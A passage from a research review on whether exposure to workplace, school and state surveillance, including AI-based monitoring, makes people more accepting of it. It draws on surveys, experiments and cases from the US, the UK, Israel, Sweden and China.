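| Performance of all kinds | 37 | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 |

The result for stress is the firmest. If half of a group is monitored, a correlation of 0.19 means the average monitored person is more stressed than roughly 65 percent of the unmonitored people. The result for satisfaction is less informative than it looks, because the effect seems to vary widely between workplaces, and monitoring may clearly lower satisfaction in some and raise it in others.

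Much of that variation seems to depend on how the employer monitors. Workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Ravid and colleagues class tracking typing speed as less invasive than tracking location, and reading personal email as the most invasive of the three. Purpose mattered too. Workers monitored for appraisal, reward or punishment had worse attitudes than unmonitored workers, with a correlation of −0.20 between monitoring and attitudes, compared with 0.05 when the purpose was safety or record-keeping. Monitoring without a stated purpose did not improve performance.

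None of these features clearly reduced stress. The correlation between monitoring and stress was between 0.15 and 0.19 for every purpose tested, although the figure for safety and record-keeping is based on four samples and could be zero. No study had measured stress under monitoring meant only to help workers improve, so it may be an exception.

Hertel-Fernandez found that monitoring used for discipline was linked to worse well-being, but monitoring that workers thought was there to protect them or help them do better was not. Workers under more intensive productivity monitoring also reported more anxiety and more injuries, after adjusting for differences between workers and workplaces. But this was a single survey, and a harsh employer may both monitor more and cause stress in other ways.

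These results show that monitoring bothers people, but not whether it bothers them less after a few years. Ravid and colleagues sorted studies by the purpose, target and timing of the monitoring, not by how long it had been going on.

### Few clues about change over time

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) cites the most direct evidence of growing acceptance, which comes from the consultancy Gartner. In 2015, 10 percent of employees were willing to let their employer track personal data. In 2018, 30 percent were, and 50 percent were if the employer was open about the purpose.

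That is a large rise in three years, but the figures don't show whether the willing employees were being tracked themselves, so we can't tell whether being monitored made people more accepting of it. People may also have had different kinds of data in mind in 2018, after several more years of fitness trackers and smartphones. Both surveys came before the pandemic, when many more people began working from home under remote monitoring.

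Other research follows workers over time but examines something other than acceptance. *The Invisible Eye?* found that call quality was better when performance assessments were closer together, but people can work well under a system they hate. For *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks over the internet, in three waves to learn why workers comply with algorithmic surveillance, alter it or resist it. A worker who needs the money may comply with a system they would vote to abolish, so compliance doesn't show acceptance either.

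None of these studies compares the same workers' opinions before monitoring began and after they had lived with it. An employer with many sites could make such a study possible by introducing monitoring at a randomly chosen half of them a year before the rest. Researchers would survey everyone beforehand, after three months and after a year. They would ask separately about stress, complaints and approval to distinguish habituation and resignation from a real change of mind.

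### Would you rather be judged by software?

AI makes monitoring cheaper, and it also replaces human judgment of workers with judgment by software. Two teams of psychologists tested how people react to being judged by software instead of a person and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Raveendhran and Fast ran five experiments with a total of 3,499 participants. In the first, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a test and text them feedback. In one version an algorithm did everything, and in the other a human analyst worked with the data. Most students (79.4 percent) chose the version with only the algorithm. In the second experiment, 215 business students rated two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or a person controlled a badge tracking their social interactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average likelihood of accepting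 the job was 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the person. They also expected to feel freer and worry less about being judged with the algorithm than with the person.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people felt less free when monitored by an algorithm than by a person. In one of their four experiments, 157 students on Zoom thought up ideas for a theme park while either an "AI Technology Feed" or a research assistant supposedly monitored them. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. The students then worked alone. Of the students in the AI condition, 30.9 percent later criticized the monitoring, compared with 6.6 percent in the research assistant condition. Students in the AI condition also came up with fewer ideas, an average of 6.07 compared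 with 8.37.

The assistant had delivered the message in person and the AI in writing, which might have explained the difference. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people and made the two conditions as alike as they could. The gaps shrank but did not disappear. This time, 11.7 percent criticized the AI and nobody criticized the assistant, and participants averaged 6.18 ideas with the AI and 7.74 with the assistant.

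Schlund and Zitek think the purpose of the monitoring explains much of the conflict. People may welcome an algorithm that gives them private feedback but feel constrained by one that grades them, because they doubt it will understand what they were doing. To test this, they asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone while either software or a person analyzed some of their calls. Raveendhran and Fast had already varied the purpose in a similar way, asking 1,101 employed adults to imagine wearing a badge while training new staff. Scores below range from 1 to 7.

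| What participants rated | Purpose of the monitoring | Software analyzes the data | A person analyzes the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to accept the badge (Raveendhran and Fast) | Feedback only | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| Willingness to accept the badge (Raveendhran and Fast) | Business and personnel decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Felt autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | Feedback only | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Felt autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
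| Intention to quit (Schlund and Zitek) | Feedback only | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| Intention to quit (Schlund and Zitek) | Evaluation | 5.20 | 4.92 |

Schlund and Zitek's participants felt less autonomy when monitored by software than by a person, but only when the monitoring was used to evaluate them. The difference in their intention to quit could easily be due to chance. The purpose of the monitoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because Raveendhran and Fast's participants preferred software even when the company would use the data to make decisions about them.

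The studies also made different comparisons, which may matter more. Raveendhran and Fast compared software alone with software plus a person, since the badge recorded the same things in both cases. In Schlund and Zitek's Zoom experiments, the person replaced the software. Someone who has to wear a badge all day might well prefer that nobody look at the data, but still prefer an ordinary supervisor to the badge. The Zoom students had also just received criticism that many of them might have thought unfair. Such criticism may be more annoying from a machine, because there is nobody to explain yourself to.

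This doesn't account for the phone-sales experiment, in which the company analyzed recorded calls either way and nobody was reproached. The kind of data could explain that result. A badge that tracks chats with colleagues might pick up something embarrassing, so people may worry more about a human seeing the data. With a sales call, they may worry more that software will miss the context. However, Raveendhran and Fast also found a preference for software in a call center, where a smartwatch tracked job-related behavior. That program was optional and promised higher bonuses, which might have made people less worried about how the software would judge them.

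So both teams can be right about the situations they tested, but no single explanation fits all the results. Nobody in these experiments was monitored for long, either. A plausible guess is that workers will object less to new monitoring software if no manager looks at the data, and more once it affects their pay or gives them critical feedback.

Most people who prefer being monitored by software to being monitored by a person would still rather not be monitored at all. In another of Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, 82.4 percent of people who imagined a company without monitoring liked the situation, compared with 47.4 percent of those who imagined monitoring by an algorithm and about 41 percent of those who imagined monitoring by a person. Among people who disliked being monitored, those who imagined the algorithm expected to feel about as resigned as those who imagined a person.

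### Why staying is weak evidence

A workforce can become more accepting of monitoring without anyone in it changing their mind, because those who object are more likely to leave and less likely to apply. This can happen even if, as employers might reasonably point out, most staff stay after monitoring begins.

In an invented example, a company with 1,000 employees announces that software will score their phone calls. Half the employees accept this and half object. Over the next year, 10 percent of those who accept it and 40 percent of those who object leave the company. It replaces them with people who knew about the scoring when they applied, 80 percent of whom accept it.

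| | Accept | Object | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the announcement | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Leave within a year | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Original staff who remain | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| New hires | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| All staff a year later | 650 | 350 | 65% |

Acceptance rises from 50 to 65 percent although nobody has changed their mind. Turnover could raise acceptance even if some supporters came to oppose the scoring. If 45 of the 450 remaining supporters did so, 60.5 percent of the staff would still accept it.

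Comparing new employees with long-monitored ones gives a different wrong answer. At the end of the year, 80 percent of the new hires accept the scoring but only 60 percent of the remaining original staff do, so a researcher might conclude that being scored makes people like it less. The researcher would have to find and question the 250 people who left as well to learn that acceptance among all 1,000 original employees is still 50 percent.

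It is unclear how large this effect is in real companies. The business students rated both monitored jobs low, which suggests that some people would avoid applying, but the students were filling in a questionnaire and didn't have to turn down a salary. In a follow-up to that experiment, Raveendhran and Fast added a third job offer from a company without monitoring, and people preferred it to both of the others. Recruits could also be more accepting for reasons unrelated to the employer, such as having been monitored at school.

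Others stay because they have no better option. Transportation and health care support workers reported especially high levels of automated management and surveillance to Hertel-Fernandez, so a driver who wants to escape it may have to change occupation as well as employer. At least one form of electronic monitoring was reported by 82 percent of Black workers, 73 percent of Hispanic workers and 65 percent of White workers, differences that reflect the jobs they tend to hold.

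As monitoring spreads, quitting becomes less useful as a way to object. A worker in Japan, where about a third of firms have monitoring tools, has a fair chance of finding an employer without them, but an American worker has much less chance. If nearly every firm monitors its staff, fewer people will quit over it, and employers may mistake the lower turnover for acceptance.

### Resistance on the job

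Workers who stay may resist without saying so. Raveendhran and Fast review earlier research in which workers avoided monitored areas, faked the activities that their employer tracked, and hid their most innovative techniques from management. This resistance is hard to see in an employer's own data, because an employee who has learned to look busy looks much like one who has accepted the system.

Objections are more visible when workers make them together, but monitoring can make doing so riskier. Hertel-Fernandez cites surveys of union organizers which found that employers used electronic surveillance in 14 percent of federally run union elections between 1999 and 2003, and 32 percent between 2016 and 2021. Workers who fear their employer is tracking their messages may be slower to join a campaign that could give them a say over the tracking.

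Unions don't necessarily try to get rid of monitoring. Some forms of it are more common among unionized workers, which Hertel-Fernandez takes as a sign that monitoring can coexist with workers having a voice. A union might, for example, accept cameras in return for a promise that managers won't use them to discipline anyone. But the pattern could also arise because unions are more common at large employers, which monitor more anyway.

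Regulators can object on workers' behalf, with mixed results. A labor agency in Washington state cited Amazon after finding that its practices, including productivity tracking, forced warehouse and delivery workers to work at unsafe speeds. A judge later cleared the company of those citations.

Staff resistance can also keep firms from adopting monitoring. The OECD asked managers whose firms had no software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers why they had not adopted any. Cost was the most common reason in all six countries. The second most common was staff resistance in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan, and a lack of skills in the United States. As AI makes monitoring cheaper, cost will matter less, and staff resistance may become the main obstacle at more firms.

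## What do pupils learn from being monitored at school?

Pupils have even less choice about monitoring than employees do, because the law requires most of them to attend school. They are also forming their first ideas about what people in authority may do. If living with monitoring teaches people to accept more of it, school is a likely place to learn this.

### What schools monitor

Most school monitoring happens on computers. Software scans what pupils write, search for and view, then alerts staff to possible self-harm, violence or rule-breaking. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell such services and compared what their websites offered. Ten companies used AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six had a team of people to review the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock. Two would respond to a crisis themselves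 and could call the police at their own discretion.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, asked American teachers what their schools did in the 2024–25 school year (*Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025).

| What the school does | Share of teachers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Monitors pupils' online activity | 89% |
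| Uses a weapons detection system | 36% |
| Tracks pupils' location through phones, school devices or digital hall passes | 34% |
| Uses facial recognition cameras, for example to check who has entered the building | 33% |
| Uses AI to confirm pupils' identity from fingerprints, face scans or similar data | 22% |
| Analyzes pupils' data to predict who might commit a crime or act of violence | 20% |

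These are shares of teachers, not schools. Large schools employ more teachers, and *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) cites a study that found surveillance technology to be more common in large urban high schools. The share of schools with facial recognition is therefore probably below 33 percent.

Video software can also put pupils in danger. In Baltimore in 2025, it flagged a bag of chips as a possible weapon. A school police officer reviewed the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at 16-year-old Taki Allen and handcuffed him.

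### A prediction about adults

Critics fear that children monitored at school will tolerate more monitoring as adults. *Schools Are Normalizing Intrusive Surveillance*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that children will value freedom only if they grow up where privacy and liberty are normal. *Surveillance Tech Is Supposed to Make Students Feel Safer* (Klein 2023) reports the ACLU's argument that the technology teaches pupils "the wrong lessons" about the right to live free from surveillance. The legal scholar Citron (2024) argues that monitored children become less willing to try unusual ideas, which undermines the school's job of educating democratic citizens.

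The prediction is about adults, so testing it requires evidence from after pupils leave school. Their opinions at school can't settle it. A 15-year-old may accept monitoring software on a laptop because the school owns the laptop and has a duty to look after children, yet object at 30 if the police or an employer does the same thing. Another may hate the software at 15 and later remember it as an ordinary part of growing up.

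There has been little time to collect such evidence, because schools adopted online monitoring widely only in the past decade or so. The Americans aged 25 to 34 who were so opposed to license-plate readers in 2026 had nearly all left school by 2020, so the software monitored many of them only briefly or not at all.

### Did pupils become more comfortable?

CDT has surveyed high school students about monitoring every year since 2021. Each year it questions a different group of students, along with parents and teachers. The table combines figures from CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021), *Hidden Harms* (2022), *Off Task* (2023), *Out of Step* (2025, reporting the 2024 survey) and *Hand in Hand*.

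| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who say their school monitors online activity | 84% | 89% | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| Students comfortable with this monitoring | 50% | 63% | 52% | 49% | 57% |
| Parents comfortable with it | – | – | 68% | 62% | 63% |
| Students concerned about the privacy of their school data | 56% | 57% | 62% | 50% | 49% |
| Parents concerned about it | 69% | 61% | 73% | 60% | 69% |

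The 2025 comfort figures are 63 and 57 percent. The higher one is presumably for parents, who were also more comfortable than students in 2023 and 2024. If it is for students, their comfort rose even more than the table shows.

In *Out of Step*, CDT reported that the share of students comfortable with monitoring fell from 63 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in 2024. But the 63 percent may come from a different question. In 2022, 63 percent of students were comfortable with monitoring during school hours and only 30 percent with monitoring all the time, while the questions in 2021, 2023 and 2024 didn't mention hours. Without the 2022 figure, the share was 50 percent in 2021, 52 percent in 2023 and 49 percent in 2024, then rose to at least 57 percent.

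That last rise is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of more than 1,000 students. High school students in 2025 had also probably spent more of their childhood with monitoring software than those in 2021, so the rise could be an early sign of norm drift. But it happened in a single year, after three surveys with almost no change, and use of the software had been flat since 2022. A slow change in norms would more likely have produced a gradual rise.

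Parents' concern about data privacy moved by 8 to 13 points every year, changing direction each time, so one year's change is weak evidence of a trend. News of data breaches may partly explain these swings, since 20 percent of parents in the 2023 survey had received notice of a breach, compared with 12 percent in 2024. Yet concern also fell from 70 to 56 percent among parents who knew of no breach.

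In the 2021 survey, 56 percent of the students who said their school monitored them were comfortable with it. Since 50 percent of all students were comfortable with monitoring, only about three in ten of the others could have been. The difference could be a status quo effect, or schools may have bought the software where families already approved of it.

The monitored students were also more guarded. Of these students, 58 percent agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts because they knew someone was monitoring them online, compared with 36 percent of students who knew of no monitoring at their school. Some in the second group were probably thinking of other kinds of monitoring. Even so, pupils seem able to feel comfortable with monitoring while hiding things from it, much as the Finnish volunteers got used to cameras at home partly by avoiding them.

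Pupils' comfort with monitoring software depended on its purpose. In 2022, about eight in ten were comfortable with monitoring that identified urgent threats to other people, and about two-thirds with monitoring for mental health crises. But among teachers whose schools used monitoring, 70 percent said it was used to detect violations of disciplinary policy, and only 47 percent said it was used to detect mental health crises.

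Students who saw more of the consequences of monitoring were less accepting of it, as in Dencik and Cable's focus groups. In 2024, 35 percent of LGBTQ+ students were comfortable with monitoring, compared with 55 percent of other students. In schools with monitoring, 65 percent of LGBTQ+ students said it had got them or another student into trouble, compared with 53 percent of others.

### The hidden curriculum

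*School Surveillance in Context* (Birnhack and Perry-Hazan, 2020) draws on interviews with 83 pupils in grades 10 to 12 from 39 schools in Israel. The interviews suggest that pupils' views of cameras are closely tied to their views of the school, particularly how far pupils and staff trust each other. A pupil who trusts the teachers can accept a camera as protection, while one who doesn't may resent it as a sign of suspicion. British support for police facial recognition depended on trust in a similar way.

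If trust matters this much, years of being filmed at school won't necessarily make pupils more tolerant of cameras. Pupils who accept cameras from a head teacher they trust might later reject an employer's cameras if they don't trust the employer.

Schools also teach through their rules and routines, and education researchers call this teaching the hidden curriculum. Cameras can become part of it, because pupils can learn what rights to expect from how the principal uses them. Some Israeli principals use footage to gather evidence against pupils while paying little attention to the pupils' side of the story. Their pupils may learn that someone accused on video evidence doesn't need to be heard. Other principals watch live, partly to care for pupils and partly to police them. Some show trust by not looking at the footage, but this can backfire if pupils don't believe them.

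A school could use the same cameras to teach pupils that people who monitor others must follow rules, by explaining who may see the footage and letting pupils challenge how staff use it. But in *CCTV surveillance in primary schools* (Birnhack, Perry-Hazan and German Ben-Hayun), researchers interviewed 57 children aged 9 to 12 at three schools with cameras and found that staff at all three had never discussed the cameras with them.

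The adults in charge may not know the rules either. Perry-Hazan and Birnhack found in *Privacy, CCTV, and School Surveillance in the Shadow of Imagined Law* that Israeli principals wrongly assumed there was a law to guide them when they installed cameras. In the United States, most families sign a form before a pupil gets a school laptop, and a pupil who signs one may learn that consent is a formality. When CDT asked in 2022, fewer than half of the parents and students who had signed such a form remembered that it described how the school would track pupils online.

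### After they leave school

In *Discipline and Participation*, Kupchik and Catlaw used a long-running American national survey and found that young adults whose schools had suspended them were less likely to vote and volunteer. In another American study, described by Education Week (2023), Furtado and colleagues compared the school discipline of more than 15,300 students with their voting as adults. The findings suggested that more inclusive ways of managing behavior might help civic engagement.

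Bruch and Soss (2018) suggest in *Schooling as a formative political experience* that school discipline could have lasting effects because school gives most people their first experience of public authority. Monitoring can be part of that experience. In CDT's 2024 survey, 57 percent of students at schools with online monitoring said that it had got them or another student into trouble. But most trouble at school doesn't end in suspension, so findings about suspended pupils may not apply to everyone whose laptop the school monitors.

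People who stay away from the polls may still disapprove of surveillance. A young man whose school suspended him might distrust the police and dislike their cameras, but see no point in telling the city council. If harsh schooling works this way, it leaves pupils resigned to surveillance they still dislike.

A bigger problem is that pupils in heavily monitored schools already differ from other pupils. According to Ray and Boitey, the schools with the most surveillance technology also have more low-income and minority pupils. Many of those pupils live in places with more police, and may have parents who distrust the police. If they distrust the police at 25, the reason may be their neighbourhood or their parents rather than the school's cameras.

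The same difficulty affects a survey of nearly 55,000 pupils at 98 Maryland schools. According to Safety+Health's *Students feel less safe in schools with indoor security cameras*, pupils felt less safe, less fairly treated and less supported in schools that used indoor cameras more. The cameras may have made pupils uneasy, as cameras may have done on Britain's Westcap Estate, but principals also have more reason to install them where pupils already feel unsafe.

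The high school students CDT questioned in 2021 are now in their early twenties. Researchers could ask people that age what monitoring they would accept from the police or an employer, and compare answers by whether their school districts bought monitoring software early or late. They would need to start soon, because few American pupils now go through school without such software.

### One class in Skellefteå

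A regulator can stop a system even when families have agreed to it. A high school in Skellefteå, Sweden, used facial recognition to record when 22 students entered a classroom. The trial lasted three weeks and parents had consented, according to Privacy International's *Swedish school fined for facial recognition use*. In August 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000). This was the authority's first fine under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, according to its press release, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019).

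The authority reasoned that the students depended on the school board and the system monitored them in their everyday surroundings. The school could also have taken attendance in less intrusive ways, according to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*. The school appealed and lost. In 2021 an appeal court in Stockholm ruled that the consent could not count as voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021), so schools there can't avoid the ruling by collecting signatures.

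Most of this reasoning would still hold if Swedes grew used to facial recognition, because pupils would still depend on their schools and teachers could still call out names. But the authority also said that students had a certain expectation of privacy when they entered a classroom, and that expectation could weaken if cameras became common there.

Families and campaigners have sometimes had to act without a regulator. One Florida school district shared grades and attendance records with the police, who used them to list "potential future criminals." Ray and Boitey report that the school board ended the agreement after 30 organizations campaigned against it. In Baltimore County, the school system asked the community whether to keep its weapon-detection software only after police had pointed guns at Taki Allen.

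## What do people accept where the state has long watched them?

If living with monitoring makes people tolerate it, the effect should be clearest where a state has watched its people closely for a long time. China is the usual example. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed 6,633 internet users in four countries in August and September 2019. Among those who had heard of facial recognition, 67 percent accepted it in China, compared with 50 percent in the UK, 48 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Germany. (Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, swap the British and American figures, but the two are too close to tell apart anyway.)

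Chinese people may have got used to being watched, but these figures are poor evidence for it.

### More cameras, but not more acceptance

Of the four governments, China's had used facial recognition most extensively and Germany's least, so exposure and acceptance match at the two extremes. But four countries are too few to rule out other causes. Governments may also adopt the technology faster where people already accept it or can't vote the government out.

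The table adds answers from the same survey in *Facial Recognition* (Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues, 2020) and an estimate of how many security cameras each country had.

| | China | UK | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Accept its use in public | 50% | 39% | 35% | 37% |
| Trust government institutions "a lot" | 61% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
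| Think their government has used surveillance against its own citizens in a negative way | 13% | 41% | 54% | 46% |
| Security cameras per 100 people | 14.4 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 6.3 |

The United States had slightly more cameras per person than China and more than twice as many as Germany, yet Americans were about as wary of facial recognition in public as Germans were.

The gap between countries also depends on the question. The 67 percent comes from a question about facial recognition "in general," which includes unlocking a phone. More than 78 percent of Chinese respondents knew the technology from smartphones. The gap between China and Germany was 29 points on that question, but only 13 on a question about facial recognition in public.

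Exposure was only weakly related to acceptance among people in the same country, a comparison that removes many of the differences between countries. Germans who had come across more kinds of facial recognition were more accepting of it, but those who encountered it in public more often were less accepting. Neither kind of exposure was clearly related to acceptance in the other three countries. People in China and the United States who often used facial recognition privately were more accepting, but they may have used it because they already liked it.

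Exposure could still have an effect that these data don't show, because people are bad at reporting their own exposure. A fifth of the German respondents said they had seen facial recognition in streets and railway stations, although by 2019 it had been tried at only one station, Berlin Südkreuz.

Some research finds a smaller gap between countries. The University of Lincoln's *Public Attitudes Towards the Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2022) reports broadly similar attitudes in the UK, Australia, China and the United States. But the researchers held only focus groups in China and surveyed more than 3,000 people in the other three countries, so their results can't show how common any view is among Chinese people.

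### What supporters hope to gain

One explanation for Chinese support is that people expect facial recognition to make life more convenient and efficient. In China, 65 percent of respondents expected more convenience, compared with 20 to 30 percent in the other three countries, and Chinese respondents were also about twice as likely to expect more efficiency. Safety doesn't explain the difference between countries, because 62 percent of Chinese respondents expected the technology to increase security, about the same as in the UK and the United States.

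Social credit systems may be popular for similar reasons. In these systems, Chinese authorities reward or punish people according to how trustworthy they seem, for example by making it harder to get loans, train tickets or government jobs. By 2018, 43 city governments had tried one, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, a research summary from Stanford University. In opinion surveys, almost 80 percent of citizens support the systems. Wealthier and better-educated people can get perks such as renting a shared car without a deposit, according to Good Authority, a political science website. In the survey it describes, 76 percent said that a lack of trust in Chinese society was a problem, and respondents saw social credit as a way to fight back against con artists and polluting companies.

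If people approve of a monitoring system because it has benefited them, they have become more tolerant by learning from experience. But someone whose only experience is renting cars with a good credit score hasn't learned what happens to people who criticize the government.

Chinese people still care about privacy despite these benefits, though Western discussions of social credit often assume otherwise, according to MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020). Kostka and colleagues cite a survey of 6,100 Chinese people in which 83 percent wanted more control over their data and 75 percent wanted the option of identifying themselves by a traditional method instead of a face scan.

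### What supporters had not heard

People can only weigh the risks they know about. In the four-country survey, half of the Chinese respondents said they didn't know whether their government had misused surveillance. Only 27 percent expected facial recognition to increase surveillance, compared with 52 to 62 percent in the other countries. Those who did expect an increase were less accepting of the technology.

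Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether telling people about social credit would affect their support for it. In 2019 they randomly assigned 750 students at three elite universities to four groups. One group read about social credit being used to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about it being used for political repression, such as punishing someone who had criticized the government. The third group read about both uses, and the fourth read about neither.

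Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered it by 12 percent, or about 0.9 points. Learning about the drunk driver made no difference, perhaps because the students already knew about that side of social credit. The researchers read 646 reports on social credit from China's three most important state media outlets and found something negative in 2.8 percent of them. Only one report mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence. Yet at least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners or protesters in their social credit systems. The fall in support was larger among students who got their information only from state media.

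Missing information therefore explains some of the support, but probably not most of it, since students who had read about repression still rated the system at about 6.6 out of 10. The experiment also doesn't show whether their doubts lasted. But one short text is a weak substitute for living in a country where reporters can investigate the police. When Americans read months of news about officers misusing license-plate readers, their support seems to have fallen much further.

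Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, ran a similar experiment in spring 2023 with 2,133 Chinese internet users, most of them young. Everyone read that digital surveillance helps catch criminals and had helped control the pandemic. Some also read that the state was using it to collect data on citizens' daily activities, to suppress people it saw as threats, or both. The examples came from Chinese state media. In one, officials had used health codes, the pandemic passes on people's phones, to stop people from withdrawing their own money. Respondents then rated four kinds of monitoring from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

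| Kind of monitoring | Average support, all groups | Effect of reading about both data collection and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential communities | about 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phones' locations | about 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analyzing phone use, such as chats, searches and purchases | about 2.2 | −0.22 |

The kind of monitoring affected support much more than the texts people read. Support was more than a point lower for analyzing phone use than for public cameras, while the texts changed it by less than 0.3 points. Even people in a heavily monitored country evidently have limits, and they draw one somewhere between public cameras and analysis of their phone use.

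These results don't fit well with the idea that people accept whatever monitoring they have lived with. The state had tracked people's phones during the pandemic, yet support for location tracking was only slightly above the middle of the scale. But support might have been lower before the pandemic, and Chen and Zhan have no earlier survey for comparison.

Members of the Communist Party were less supportive of both kinds of cameras than other respondents. In *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit*, Liu also found them slightly more opposed to the harshest social credit measures, and suggested that they may be under more surveillance than most people. If so, the more heavily monitored group is less tolerant of monitoring, though the reason may be that Party members know more about how officials use the data.

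### How to ask a dangerous question

A third possible explanation for Chinese support is preference falsification, in which people publicly state a view they don't privately hold because of social or political pressure. Respondents who say they don't know whether their government has misused surveillance may simply be avoiding a risky answer. Kostka and colleagues promised respondents anonymity but could not rule out that some Chinese respondents gave false answers out of fear.

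Researchers can get around this fear with a list experiment, a survey method that hides each person's answer. Here is an example with invented numbers. Researchers divide 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. The first group sees three harmless statements:

- I like spicy food.
- I would rather live in a city than in the countryside.
- I enjoy watching sports.

Each person reports only how many of the statements they agree with, and the first group's average is 1.4. The second group sees the same list with a fourth statement, "I support facial recognition in the street," and averages 2.0. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The difference of 0.6 therefore comes from the fourth statement, so about 60 percent of people agree with it. If 85 percent say yes when an interviewer asks them directly,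 the direct question overstates support by about 25 points.

Nobody can tell what a person who answers "two" thinks of facial recognition. But an answer of "four" or "zero" from someone in the second group reveals their view, because they have agreed with every statement or with none. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people will accept or reject all of them.

The method is also imprecise, because people's tastes in food and sports add noise. If answers in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the true level of support in the example could be from about 48 to 72 percent. A direct question to all 1,000 people would give a narrower range, about 83 to 87 percent, but it would be centered on the wrong number.

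In June and November 2020, researchers used this method in two online surveys in China, each with about 2,000 people. When they asked directly in June, 94 percent supported Xi Jinping's leadership and 86 percent thought China's system of government was best. In the list experiments, support for Xi was between 65 and 70 percent, and support for the system was just over 50 percent. Even these figures may be too high, since people who think the state monitors what they do online may not trust a list experiment either. Other list experiments in China have found smaller gaps or none, though some respondents in one of them might have worried that someone could check their answers.

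These surveys covered views of the government and its leader, so they don't show how many people hide their views on cameras. But if Chinese respondents overstated their acceptance of facial recognition by 17 percentage points, the true level would be 50 percent, the same as in the UK.

Chinese respondents seem to be more honest about surveillance than about Xi. On average, they rated the analysis of their phone use on the "oppose" side of Chen and Zhan's scale. In the four-country survey, 9 percent of Chinese respondents opposed facial recognition in general, but 22 percent opposed its use in public. If fear were driving the answers, people should have been more reluctant to object to public use, where the state is more likely to be the user. Fear probably still inflates Chinese support for surveillance somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

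### One traffic camera, three regions

Comparing uses of the same cameras can help show where countries differ. In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people in China, Europe and the United States about three ways of monitoring traffic. In the first, human operators watch the footage and report accidents. In the second, AI analyzes the footage, recognizes accidents and violations, and identifies the vehicles and pedestrians involved. In the third, AI also uses facial recognition to identify people who break traffic rules and shows their photos, names and ID details on a roadside screen. Some Chinese authorities have used such screens to shame jaywalkers.

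The researchers received 720 responses and analyzed 601, about 200 from each region. The table shows average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender.

| How the system works | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watch the footage | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analyzes the footage | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analyzes it and shames offenders in public | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

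People in China, Europe and the United States accepted ordinary traffic cameras almost equally. Adding AI made no clear difference in China but lowered acceptance by about one point in Europe and the United States. Public shaming lowered acceptance by roughly another point in Europe and half a point in the United States, but only slightly in China.

All three systems record and store the same kind of footage, but they differ in who or what analyzes it and who sees the result. Changes of this kind matter in Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Europeans and Americans also thought AI made the cameras riskier and less capable. Chinese respondents saw little difference in risk or capability, so they may have accepted AI analysis because they expected less harm from it.

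The researchers suggest that decades of familiarity may explain why the regions agree about ordinary cameras, and that AI's role in everyday life, from payments to policing, may explain why Chinese respondents accept it. If they are right, Europeans and Americans should become more accepting of AI cameras as they become more common. But the study didn't test this, and the British surveys of 2022 and 2024 show no sign of such a change so far. The results would look the same if people everywhere found traffic cameras useful but differed in how far they trusted their governments with anything more powerful.

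The screens may also have seemed less outlandish to Chinese respondents because they already exist in China, while for Europeans and Americans they were only a proposal. Laurin's experiments suggest that people judge an arrangement more favorably once it is in force. The samples are another reason for caution. The researchers recruited people partly through participants' own contacts and assigned them to the region where they had lived longest in the past decade, so some of the "Chinese" respondents may have been living abroad.

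### After the Stasi

People in a former surveillance state can answer questions about monitoring without fear of the old secret police. East Germany is a particularly good case because it can be compared with West Germany, which had no Stasi.

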